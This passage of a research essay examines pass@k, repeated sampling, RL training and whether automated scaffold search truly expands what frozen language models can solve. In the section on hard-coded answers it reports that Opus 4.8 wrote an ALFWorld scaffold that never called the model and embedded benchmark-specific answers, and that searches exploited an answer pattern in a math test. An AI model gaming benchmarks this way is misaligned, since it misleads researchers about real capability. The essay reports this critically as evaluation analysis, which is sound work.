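To compute pass@k, researchers usually run N attempts per task, count the C successes and work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts would contain at least one of them:

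pass@k = 1 − (number of ways to choose k attempts from the N − C failures) / (number of ways to choose k attempts from all N).

If a model solves a task once in 128 attempts, its estimated pass@64 on that task is 50% and its pass@128 is 100%. At pass@128, a task that the model solved once by chance therefore counts as much as one it solved every time.

Brown and colleagues found that coverage often followed a power law in the number of attempts. This is surprising because the chance that any single task remains unsolved falls exponentially, which is faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the discrepancy to differences in difficulty between tasks. They confirmed on 128 MATH problems that each problem followed the exponential curve, and proved that the average across tasks follows a power law only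 if the benchmark contains enough tasks with success rates close to zero.

If success rates across a benchmark's tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 50% after one attempt, about 9% after ten and about 1% after a hundred. A single task with a success rate of 0.5 has only a 0.1% chance of remaining unsolved after ten attempts. The benchmark's unsolved share falls more slowly because the easy tasks tend to be solved early, so the remaining tasks are increasingly hard.

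Suppose p is the chance that one attempt solves a given task, and the density of tasks near p = 0 is roughly proportional to p<sup>b−1</sup>. The share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts then shrinks in proportion to k<sup>−b</sup>. Halving that share takes twice as many attempts if b is 1, but sixteen times as many if b is 0.25, as on a benchmark with many very hard tasks.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked their explanation against an exception. Other researchers had previously tried many times to get models to comply with harmful requests, and the success rate followed a power law for most models but rose faster for Llama 3 8B. All 159 prompts worked on that model within the attempts allowed, so there was no group of nearly impossible prompts to slow the curve.

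The upper limit of repeated sampling is hard to find by experiment. If a share π<sub>0</sub> of tasks has a success rate of exactly zero, coverage (the share of tasks solved at least once) approaches 1 − π<sub>0</sub>. But a task with a success rate of one in a million can't be told apart from an impossible one in any practical test. If coverage is still climbing when an experiment ends, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can reach, and the power law can extrapolate it only if the hardest tasks behave like the others.

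### Picking out the right answer

Pass@k measures how often a scaffold would succeed if it always recognized a correct answer among its attempts. Scaffolds without an automatic checker fall far short of this. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing an answer on MATH with Llama-3-8B-Instruct: taking the most common answer, taking the answer that scored highest with a reward model (a model trained to rate answers), and holding a vote weighted by those ratings. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, pass@k rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, while the largest gain from any of the three methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

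Bay and Yearick explain why voting stops improving. As the number of attempts grows, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, more attempts only make a wrong result more certain. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time and various others the rest of the time. A vote over a thousand attempts will almost always be wrong, although hundreds of those attempts will almost certainly be correct.

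Scattered errors have the opposite effect. A correct answer that comes up 20% of the time wins the vote if no wrong answer comes up as often. In a public record of 256 attempts by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at each of 500 MATH problems, the model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but voting got 45% of all 500 right. Voting accuracy had levelled off by about 64 attempts. Coverage reached 88%.

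A scaffold that could reliably pick out the correct answers would therefore gain up to 43 points on this benchmark without the model producing any new answers. The gap was about 57 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, but about 3 points for Llama-3-70B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, where voting reached 97% and coverage was 100%.

Votes might fail if attempts by the same model make the same mistakes for some shared reason. Bay and Yearick tested this by comparing five separate sessions of 256 attempts on the same 500 problems. The success rate on a given problem barely changed between sessions, and the correlation attributable to the session was about 0.0007. Attempts look strongly correlated when all the problems are pooled (about 0.4 in this record) because two attempts at the same problem tend to both succeed if it is easy and both fail if it is hard.

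The pooled correlation still matters for measuring pass@1. If ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same problem, n attempts give about as much information about a model's general accuracy as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent attempts at different problems. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, ρ was 0.47, so even 10,000 attempts at each problem were worth only about two. Someone who wants to know how good a model is at a kind of task should add problems rather than attempts. The formula treats the problems as a sample from a larger population, however. In a comparison of two scaffolds on one fixed set of tasks, extra attempts do reduce the noise.

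Different models share more of their mistakes than repeated attempts by one model do. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine models acting as judges, whose errors had an average correlation of about 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to about two independent ones.

Automatic checkers remove most of the selection problem, but they make errors. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite issues had unreliable tests that could pass or fail the same fix on different runs. With 250 attempts per issue, a flawed fix is more likely to pass at least once, which inflates coverage. Some CodeContests tests made the opposite error. For 35 of the 122 problems with known Python solutions, the tests rejected at least some correct solutions.

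### A budget shared among tasks

The formula gives every task the same number of attempts. But a user often has a fixed budget for a list of tasks, and a scaffold can vary how much of it goes to each one.

*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar et al., 2026) compares two ways to order attempts across tasks when a checker is available. One keeps working on a task until it is solved and then moves to the next. The other gives each task one attempt, drops the tasks that succeed and returns to the rest in rotation. On the five-task benchmark, if the first method starts with the impossible task, it never reaches the others. Rotation solves the easy tasks early, without anyone needing to know in advance which they are.

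Meir and colleagues show that when the power law's exponent is below 1, working on one task at a time brings diminishing returns. With an exponent of 0.5, four times the budget solves only twice as many tasks. With rotation and an unlimited supply of tasks, the number solved grows in proportion to the budget. They prove that moving on after every attempt beats making more attempts before moving on, whatever the mix of difficulties. The proof also covers checkers that make mistakes, as long as the rates at which they wrongly reject and wrongly accept answers add up to less than 1. They report that in tests on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and SWE-bench Lite, rotation reached the same coverage with fewer attempts, fewer tokens and less money.

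A scaffold that divides its attempts unevenly among tasks can beat the pass@k curve at the same average number of attempts per task. Take two tasks, one that the model always solves and one that it solves 10% of the time, with ten attempts in total. With five attempts on each task, the model solves the hard one 41% of the time. If the scaffold stops after its first success on the easy task and spends the other nine attempts on the hard one, it solves the hard task 61% of the time, although the model is no better at either task. For pass@k to be an upper bound, k therefore has to be the largest number of attempts that the scaffold may spend on any one task. A comparison at an equal average number of attempts should also let plain repeated sampling move attempts between tasks.

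### Where the bound does not apply

The bound holds for a scaffold that sends one fixed prompt and returns one of the answers, but most of the scaffolds in dispute do more.

The simplest way to get past this limit is to change the prompt. A new prompt has its own success rate, which the formula doesn't connect to the old one. The base scaffold's 128 failures on the *Blow Out* question suggest that its pass@128 is near zero, but they don't limit what a scaffold that writes a different second search can achieve. Even telling the model what went wrong on its last attempt changes the prompt. Brown and colleagues named test feedback and access to earlier attempts as obvious improvements to their method, which used neither.

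A scaffold can also combine parts of different answers, so it can succeed even when no single answer is fully correct. Suppose a task has two halves and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. A complete attempt then succeeds 1% of the time, and at least one of ten attempts succeeds 9.6% of the time. If a checker can judge each half separately, the scaffold can try each half ten times and keep a correct version of each, which succeeds 42% of the time for about the same amount of work. The advantage becomes far larger with more steps, as in the 20-step calculation by Botta and colleagues.

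Finally, a scaffold can bring in information that the prompt did not contain. To account for this, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, extended pass@k to PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may use up to T rounds of interaction with its tools. Varying k and T separately shows whether the agent succeeds when given more attempts or more chances to gather information.

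Their example, finding the nationality of a certain film's director, needs two linked searches, as the *Blow Out* question does. An agent limited to one search per attempt gets no closer to the answer even after a thousand attempts, unless it happens to know or guess the director's name. In their experiments, the search tool always returned the same paragraphs for the same query, so repeating a search found nothing new.

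Zhai and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 such questions, with zero to five rounds of search and 64 attempts at each setting. Coverage rose up to two rounds, the number the questions need, and then levelled off. Beyond that point, extra budget was better used for more attempts than for more rounds per attempt.

The bound holds for every scaffold if everything the scaffold does, including its searches and checks, counts as one attempt. But each scaffold then has its own success rate on each task and its own pass@k curve, so the bound no longer shows how one scaffold compares with another. Both must be measured to learn whether the simpler one, given enough attempts, solves nearly everything that the better one does.

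### The same dispute over reinforcement learning

Researchers have argued over a related question: whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a model new abilities or only makes it use old ones more reliably. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This changes the weights, so it is not scaffolding, but both sides measure its effect with pass@k, and their disagreements show what that measure can and cannot settle.

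Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their reinforcement-learning-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models caught up and passed them on every benchmark as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems at k = 128 than its trained counterpart. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

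On the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the base model solved at least once nearly every problem that the trained model solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, so the training had not taught a style of reasoning that the base model would hardly ever produce. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what this training can reach. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did raise the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, for every k they tested.

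A high pass@k can come from bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get any given problem right about 64% of the time within 1,024 attempts, without doing any mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that base models benefit from such guesses far more than models trained with reinforcement learning do, and that this hides a real improvement from the training.

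They proposed counting an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. A smaller model judged the reasoning, and they checked a sample of its judgements by hand. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-weight model beat its base model at every k up to 1,024. They argue that correct reasoning leads to correct answers more often than faulty reasoning does, so even a reward based only on the answer favours correct reasoning on average.

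Hand checks make it unlikely that guesses account for most of the base models' coverage on problems they rarely solve. Yue and colleagues checked problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time, where guessing should matter most. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one solution with valid reasoning. On the AIME, it was 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case. Brown and colleagues had also checked 105 correct GSM8K answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found valid reasoning in over 90%. These samples are small, and one valid solution to a problem does not show that most of the model's correct answers were valid.

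Programming is a better test of the argument, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming as in mathematics. Wen and colleagues cite another group's trained model, which kept a lead over its base model on recent programming problems at large k, so the evidence from code is also mixed.

Training may make some new tasks solvable and still lower total coverage, if it makes more tasks unsolvable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model usually makes eight attempts per problem at each training step. If one of the eight succeeds, the success rate is probably around 1/8, and pass@256 is then practically 1. Further training on that problem cannot raise coverage, but it can narrow the range of solutions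 the model tries.

Pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on hard benchmarks. During ordinary training, some problems that the base model failed in 256 attempts also became solvable, but others stopped being solvable.

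Their claim that one success in eight settles the matter is a little too strong. A problem with a true success rate of 1% has about an 8% chance of being solved at least once in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is 92%, which still leaves room for improvement. This doesn't undermine their main result, which comes from comparing the kinds of training directly.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly argues that coverage can grow only if the model puts more probability on correct solutions, and that training on a model's own attempts mostly redistributes probability among attempts it could already make. Distillation and search can do more because they supply attempts the model would not have made. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that the outcome depends on how close the base model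 is to solving the task.

**Agents.** Zhai and colleagues asked whether the conclusion changes when a model can use tools. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions with a search tool and compared it with the untrained model at 64 attempts and, where search was available, five rounds of it:

| Test set (100 problems each) | Solved by the base model | Solved by the trained model | Newly solved | Lost |
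|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tools | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Questions needing two separate searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Questions whose second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the last set, the untrained model was slightly ahead at k = 1, by 36.3% to 33.5%, but the trained one pulled ahead as k rose. This is the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found, and Zhai and colleagues take it as evidence that the training expanded what the agent could do. Training on written expert solutions to the same 200 questions had the opposite effect, and the agent gained three questions but lost seven.

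These numbers are too small to be strong evidence. If each of the six questions whose result changed on the last set had been equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. Six results also changed on the mathematics set, which the training did not cover, with three in each direction.

Zhai and colleagues describe the newly solved questions as ones the base model could not solve in any number of attempts, but they tested only 64 attempts. A question that the base model solves 1% of the time goes unsolved in 64 attempts more often than not. They also conclude that training shifted the agent towards search strategies that the base model already used occasionally. If so, enough attempts by the base model might have solved some of the same questions.

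On this evidence, the training may have expanded what the model can solve in 64 attempts while only eliciting what it could already solve in several thousand. The same ambiguity affects comparisons between scaffolds, where a few tasks with success rates near 1% can be solved or missed by chance.

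## Whether optimized scaffolds solve new tasks or the same tasks more often

If a better scaffold only solves the same tasks more often, the base scaffold should catch up when both get many attempts. If the better scaffold stays ahead, it probably solves tasks that the base scaffold can't. Kim and colleagues ran this test on scaffolds produced by an automated search, with 64 or 128 attempts per task.

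They searched with the method of Lee and colleagues, trying up to 40 scaffolds per search and keeping the one that scored best on validation tasks. They also ran a stronger system under the base scaffold, which shows what a user could gain from a larger model or from higher reasoning effort, a setting that lets a model reason for longer before it answers.

| Tests | Frozen model | Stronger system | Test tasks | Attempts per task |
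|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming diseases, criminal charges and chemical ingredients | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | 212, 100 and 100 | 64 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | 300 | 128 |
| AppWorld | GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 168 | 128 |

The tests in the first row are static, because the model answers from a fixed description. HotpotQA and AppWorld are interactive, because the model's searches and actions determine what it reads next.

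### Static tests

On LawBench, the test of criminal charges, GPT-OSS-20B with the improved scaffold led a model about six times its size by 16.05 points when each had one attempt per task. The larger model had overtaken it by the eleventh attempt and led by 4.00 points after 64. The figures below are the percentages of tasks solved at least once.

| Test | 20B, base scaffold, 1 attempt | 20B, improved, 1 attempt | 120B, base, 1 attempt | 20B, base, 64 attempts | 20B, improved, 64 attempts | 120B, base, 64 attempts |
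|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases | 82.1 | 84.7 | 85.1 | 95.8 | 94.8 | 95.8 |
| Criminal charges | 18.9 | 44.0 | 28.0 | 53.0 | 56.0 | 60.0 |
| Chemical ingredients | 6.3 | 9.6 | 16.9 | 28.0 | 32.0 | 35.0 |

The base scaffold solved 53 of the 100 LawBench tasks at least once. The improved scaffold solved 49 of those and 7 others. The 49 shared tasks account for 21.02 points of the improved scaffold's 25.14-point gain in single-attempt score, so most of the gain came from solving the same tasks more often.

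The way the two scaffolds choose examples may explain this. Kim and colleagues ran the model at temperature zero, but the base scaffold draws new random solved examples for each attempt. The improved scaffold looks up material relevant to the case, so it may regularly solve tasks that the base scaffold solves only when it happens to draw a useful example.

The improved scaffold solved seven LawBench tasks that the base scaffold failed in all 64 attempts at each, and luck does not explain the difference. These tasks added 4.64 points to the single-attempt score, so the improved scaffold solved them on about 66% of attempts on average, and at least three of them more than half the time. That is expansion under the usual definition. But the improved scaffold also lost four tasks, which cancels much of the expansion. If each of the eleven changed tasks had been equally likely to go either way,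 a split at least as uneven as seven to four would occur about 55% of the time. The net gain also disappeared when the researchers built the scaffold's memory once and reused it, instead of rebuilding it for each attempt.

The other two static tests provide weaker evidence about coverage. On the chemistry test, the improved scaffold solved seven tasks that the base scaffold had not, and failed three that the base scaffold had solved. But the seven produced only about 12 successes in 448 attempts, and the base scaffold had solved each of the other three just once, so another run could easily change which of these tasks count as solved. On the disease test, guessing at random among the 22 diseases would give at least one correct answer in 64 attempts about 95% of the time. All three systems score about that, so their coverage at 64 attempts is weak evidence of what they can diagnose.

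Two further checks make the LawBench pattern more credible. With GPT-OSS-120B as the frozen model, an improved scaffold raised the single-attempt score from 27.95% to 38.66%, but coverage went from 60% to 59%. Kim and colleagues also ran the whole search three times, and each time GPT-OSS-20B ended below the larger model at 64 attempts across the static tests.

**New domains.** The same improved scaffold did worse than the base scaffold on three classification tests that the search had not used, covering financial reports, emotions in short texts and customers' requests to a bank. After 64 attempts, its coverage was lower by 6.00, 8.00 and 11.33 points respectively. It had a small lead on the first two tests with one attempt, but lost it by the second attempt.

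One reason is in the scaffold's code, which chooses a prompt based on the number and length of a test's labels. For a test with many short labels, it chooses a prompt that lets the model give several answers. This suits LawBench, where a case can involve several charges, but the banking test also has many short labels and accepts only one answer. When a customer living in the United States asked for a new card, the model gave two labels and was marked wrong, although one was correct. Some of the gain on LawBench may therefore have come from fitting its answer format.

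### Hard questions on interactive tests

Kim and colleagues reported two searches for better scaffolds on HotpotQA. Both resulting scaffolds put Qwen3-8B ahead of Qwen3-32B on a single attempt, and one kept it ahead after 128 attempts. But neither put it ahead on the questions labeled hard. The table shows how many hard questions each system solved at least once in 128 attempts.

| Hard tasks | Base scaffold | Improved scaffolds | Stronger system |
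|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (41 questions) | 70.73% (29) | 70.73% to 73.17% (29 to 30) | 78.05% (32) |
| AppWorld (63 tasks) | 82.54% (52) | 88.89% to 92.06% (56 to 58) | 92.06% (58) |

The researchers then repeated the HotpotQA search with more hard questions. The share of hard questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly on a single attempt rose from 56.88% to 59.28%, almost the same as the larger model's 59.51%. Coverage stayed at 73.17%, so the model answered the same number of hard questions but did so more reliably.

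The gap in coverage is only two or three questions, so it is weak evidence that the weights set a limit. None of the 40 scaffolds matched the larger model at any number of attempts, which is stronger evidence. But all 40 came from one search, and Kim and colleagues compared them with the same run of the larger model on the same 41 questions. A few facts stored in Qwen3-32B's weights but not in Qwen3-8B's could produce the whole pattern.

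On AppWorld the gains in coverage were larger. The improved scaffolds solved four to six hard tasks that the base scaffold did not solve, and at best matched the same model at high effort. The original grader could have distorted this result because it rejects otherwise correct attempts that also give an unrequested answer. Under that rule, GPT-OSS-120B scored below GPT-OSS-20B. Kim and colleagues accepted such attempts in their final measurements, repeated the search with the new rule, and found the same pattern.

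In one comparison, a smaller model with an improved scaffold solved more questions than a larger model with the base scaffold. Across the 300 HotpotQA questions tested, GPT-OSS-20B with the improved scaffold solved 89.00% in 128 attempts, while GPT-OSS-120B with the base scaffold solved 85.33%, a difference of 11 questions. The comparison doesn't include GPT-OSS-120B with an improved scaffold of its own.

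### The same number of attempts spent differently

Kim and colleagues did not count the cost of finding the improved scaffold. Wang and colleagues counted the attempts that a search uses up, and compared four ways of spending five attempts per task on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1:

- **Independent attempts:** the model starts afresh each time.
- **Successive revision:** each attempt starts from a summary of the last one.
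- **Scaffold search:** after each round, the model edits one scaffold that all the tasks share.
- **Scaffold revision per task:** after each attempt, the model edits a scaffold for that task alone.

The experiments used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, started from a scaffold with only a command line, and averaged two runs. Without access to the tests, the model had to judge its own work. With access, it learned whether each attempt had passed, and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

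| Method | No tests: final answer correct | With tests: solved in any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the starting scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% (one attempt only) |
| Independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Successive revision | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Scaffold search | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Scaffold revision per task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Scaffold search came last of the four methods in both columns. The search ran each task once per round, so its 79.0% counts tasks solved under at least one of the successive scaffolds. Five attempts with one unchanged scaffold solved more tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the search's gain came from making several attempts.

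Nearly all of the average gap comes from GPT-5.4 mini, which solved 64.6% of the tasks with scaffold search and 74.1% with independent attempts. The two methods were nearly tied for the larger models. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 83.2% with scaffold search and 84.8% with independent attempts, and GPT-5.4 solved 89.3% and 87.1%. GPT-5.4 mini also had to edit its own scaffold, whereas Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 edit the scaffolds for much smaller models. The results are therefore little evidence of how much a weak model would gain if a strong model edited its scaffold.

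Wang and colleagues also compared single-attempt scores when tests were available, reporting 69.7% for scaffold search and 82.0% for independent attempts. This comparison favors independent attempts, because their score already uses the tests to pick out a successful attempt. It is fairer to compare the search with the starting scaffold, which scored 67.6%. By that measure, the search gained about 2 points on the tasks it had trained on.

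A scaffold search could still be worthwhile if the resulting scaffold helped on new tasks, because users could run the search once and use the scaffold in all their later work. Wang and colleagues tested this by searching on 45 tasks, using 10 more to choose among the scaffolds, and measuring the chosen scaffold's performance on the remaining 34. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 did not change, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. The average stayed at 63.2%.

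This is weak evidence that the true gain is zero. With 34 tasks and two runs, a single result moves a model's score by about 1.5 points, so the test could easily have missed a gain of several points. Ten validation tasks are also very few for choosing a scaffold. Raising the limit from five attempts to ten gave no gain on the held-out tasks either, although the researchers tried this only with Claude Opus 4.6.

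The edits to the scaffolds better explain the poor results. When the model revised scaffolds task by task, it mostly wrote down fixes for particular failures. In one task, the agent had to recover data from a damaged database, and opening the database deleted the file it needed. The model added an instruction to make a copy first, and later attempts passed. That instruction helps with damaged databases but not with most other tasks. Wang and colleagues found that such notes mainly saved time on tasks the agent could already solve, while the same hard tasks stayed unsolved.

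### Tasks gained and lost

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, tested four search methods on GPT-5.4. They ran each method from two starting scaffolds on two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2 and a set of 97 customer-service tasks for a bank, and gave each scaffold eight attempts per task. Each of the 16 resulting scaffolds solved some tasks that its starting scaffold had missed and failed some that its starting scaffold had solved.

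Changes in coverage ranged from −3.1 to +11.3 points on the banking tasks and from −3.4 to +2.2 points on Terminal-Bench 2, where the largest change was three tasks. One new scaffold raised average accuracy on the banking tasks by 5.2 points while gaining thirteen tasks and losing ten. The best banking result was clearer, with fifteen tasks gained and four lost.

Part of this turnover is chance. A scaffold that solves a task 10% of the time will miss it in all of eight attempts 43% of the time, so two runs of the same scaffold would also show gains and losses. Eight attempts are too few to tell whether a scaffold made new tasks solvable or raised the success rate on hard ones. The results still weaken the claims for some search methods. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) reported that its method raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7 to 77.0. In *Beneath the Surface*, the same method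 gained 4.4 points with one starting scaffold and 2.1 with the other, and coverage rose by only one task in each case. Wang and colleagues also used this method in their matched-budget study, but switched off a component that looks up scaffolds other people have tuned for the benchmark.

Other searches have done better on new tasks. *RRSI* (2026) tries to prevent overfitting, in which a scaffold becomes too specific to the tasks used to develop it, by limiting how a search proposes and selects changes. Its scaffolds improved scores on every held-out set, including gains of 3.5 to 4.7 points on three benchmarks unlike those in the search. On those three, the method that Kim and colleagues used gained 0.9 points on average, and *Agentic Harness Engineering* lowered scores.

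Some of the largest gains are again on AppWorld. In *Learning from Research* (2026), a better scaffold raised a Qwen model's score on the benchmark's normal test by 12.4 points, closing about three quarters of its gap to GPT-5.4. The same scaffold raised the score by 14.0 points on a harder test with two apps the search had never used. *Raven* (2026) reports that searched scaffolds improved Qwen3.6-27B on held-out tasks from seven benchmarks, with the largest gain, 15.4 points, on AppWorld.

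These results show that scaffold improvements can carry over to new tasks, contrary to what the 34 Terminal-Bench tasks suggested. But the results are single-attempt or average scores, so they don't show whether the optimized scaffolds solved tasks that the starting scaffold would have missed in a hundred attempts. Kim and colleagues found that the gains on AppWorld were smaller at 128 attempts than at one.

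### Long games

Wang and colleagues thought that Terminal-Bench left too little room for improvement and depended too little on the scaffold, so they turned to long games. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games, the agent gets no instructions and has to work out the rules by playing. They compared agents that kept one scaffold throughout a game with agents that could change theirs as they played, allowing each up to 2,000 moves per game.

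The starting scaffold was VISTA, a program designed for such games, with its memory switched off. A second version had VISTA's usual notes, and a third could also write tools, skills and automatic rules. The 25 games have 183 levels in total.

| Model and measure | Fixed scaffold, no notes | With notes | Notes, tools, skills and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, score | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
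| Claude Opus 4.8, levels completed | 112 | 136 | 154 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, score | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, levels completed | 88 | 114 | 121 |

The reported 80% gain is measured from the first column to the last, and part of it comes from restoring notes that VISTA normally has. Compared with ordinary VISTA, the score rose 31% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 47% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

The score also combines efficiency with success. For each completed level, it squares the ratio of human moves to agent moves, so an agent that takes twice as many moves as the human gets a quarter of the credit. Measured in levels completed, the gain from the first column to the last is about 38% for both models. GPT-5.6 Terra completed only seven more levels with tools than with notes alone, but the difference varied widely between games. It completed nine more levels across two games, which account for about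 60% of the difference in score.

In one of those two games, GPT-5.6 Terra had to match small symbols. With notes alone, it misread them, tried combinations for more than a thousand moves and completed one of the six levels. When it could write tools, it wrote one that extracted the exact shapes and another that recognized a symbol after rotation or reflection, and it completed all six levels in 256 moves. In another game, Claude Opus 4.8 completed all eight levels either way, but needed 271 moves with notes and 104 with tools. The tools' effect looks like expansion in the first game and elicitation in the second.

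The published results call for caution because they appear to come from one playthrough per game. More editing did not always help. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra completed four levels with the fixed scaffold but only one with full editing. The comparison also matches moves but not computation, because the budget counted only moves. With tools, Claude Opus 4.8 ran its own programs about 130 times per game.

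The other games came from EdgeBench, where the agent writes a program to play a game, submits it and improves it after seeing the score. The limit for these games was 12 hours, including time spent editing the scaffold. With the revised scaffold, Claude Opus 4.8's average score rose from 48.3 to 54.7 out of 100 and GPT-5.4's from 45.9 to 49.8, an average relative gain of about 11%. The revised scaffold scored lower in three of the ten comparisons, which covered only five games and two models. The scores measure how well the programs play, so they cannot show whether any unsolvable task became solvable.

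The experiments on both sets of games also differ from the usual scaffold search, because the agent changed the scaffold for one game while playing it, and nobody tested the result on other games. The gains are evidence that a frozen model does better when it can build tools for the problem it is working on, but not that a search can find one scaffold that helps everywhere.

### What separates static from interactive tasks

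In a static task, the scaffold can only rearrange fixed information, such as a case description and a pool of solved examples. Repeated attempts with different examples cover many of the useful arrangements. In an interactive task, an early action determines what the model sees later, so if every attempt makes the same bad early choice, none of them reaches the information it needs.

The *Blow Out* question shows this in numbers. The chance of a correct answer is roughly

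p = r × a,

where r is the chance that an attempt retrieves the page on the producer and a is the chance that the model answers correctly once it has that page. Over 128 attempts each, r was 0 under the base scaffold and about 98% under the improved one. If every correct answer came from an attempt that retrieved the page, a was also about 98%. Qwen3-8B could read the page perfectly well, and almost the whole difference came from r.

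Repeated sampling makes up for a small *a* because another attempt may read the same page correctly, but it doesn't help when *r* is zero, as in Zhai and colleagues' example of an agent limited to one search.

But a better scaffold doesn't always expand what the system can solve on interactive tasks. Scaffold search gained almost nothing on Terminal-Bench. A plain command line already lets the model read any file and run any program, so the base scaffold rarely keeps it from information it needs. Allowing more interaction doesn't always help either. Kim and colleagues let Qwen3-8B make 12 searches and 12 model calls per HotpotQA question instead of 2 and 4, with more pages per search. Average coverage after 128 attempts was 87.22% with the looser limits and 87.78% with the tighter ones.

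Hard-coded answers can also make a scaffold appear to expand the set of tasks a model can solve. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined scaffolds for ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks in a text-based simulation. Opus 4.8 wrote a scaffold for a tiny model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, that solved every task used in the search. The scaffold had grown from 66 lines of code to 503, and it never called the model. Instead, it listed where objects usually are and which appliance to use for each job. By pass@k, this system solves many new tasks, but Qwen3.5-0.8B contributes nothing to solving them.

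Ding and colleagues split such gains into three parts. They measured the effect of extra computation by giving the base scaffold as much computation as the improved one, and the effect of benchmark-specific tricks by removing them from the improved scaffold. The remaining gain is the most that could carry over to other tasks. Across 21 combinations of model, benchmark and search method with statistically significant gains, benchmark-specific tricks accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%.

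Those tricks also worked on held-out ALFWorld games, because the same rules apply throughout the benchmark. A static mathematics test had the same problem. In 21 of the 35 questions used for one search, one answer option was that another option was correct but a stronger result could be proved, and this was always the right answer. All three search methods found this pattern and built it into their scaffolds. The test questions had the same pattern, so using it raised held-out scores too.

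It is therefore more useful to ask whether the base scaffold keeps the model from information or actions that the task requires. On HotpotQA, badly written searches keep the model from information it needs, and in some of the visual games the scaffold gave it no way to read exact pixels. This distinction fits the results better than the division into static and interactive tasks, but Kim and colleagues did not test it directly. Their static and interactive tests also used different models, different numbers of attempts and different stronger systems. On AppWorld, the stronger system was the same model with more reasoning, which may be easier to match than a model six times larger.

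### An experiment that would settle the matter

A decisive experiment would give the same frozen model the same questions in two forms. The static form would include all the pages needed to answer in the prompt, mixed with irrelevant ones, while the interactive form would require the model to find those pages itself. Researchers would run several independent scaffold searches on each form and test the resulting scaffolds on held-out hard questions. Any difference in results between the forms would come from the need to find information.

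The test needs many more hard questions than the 41 from HotpotQA. If two scaffolds disagree on about a tenth of the questions, it takes roughly 300 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in coverage. The test should also include at least one other model family and a proposer stronger than the frozen model, as in the work of Kim and colleagues.

After the first 128 attempts, the researchers should rerun both scaffolds on every question that only one of them solved. About 3,000 failures in a row would rule out a success rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence. With 30 such questions, that takes up to 90,000 attempts per scaffold, which is feasible for a small model. As Ding and colleagues did, they should also give the base scaffold as much computation as the improved one and remove answers or tricks specific to the benchmark.

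If the base scaffold eventually solves nearly all the extra questions in both forms, the improved scaffolds mostly save attempts. If it does so in the static form but still fails after thousands of attempts in the interactive one, the improved scaffolds expand what the system can solve by reaching information that the base scaffold misses. If it still fails in both forms, some of the expansion must come from how a scaffold organizes the model's work on information it already has.

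## Why gains from automated prompt and scaffold optimization flatten

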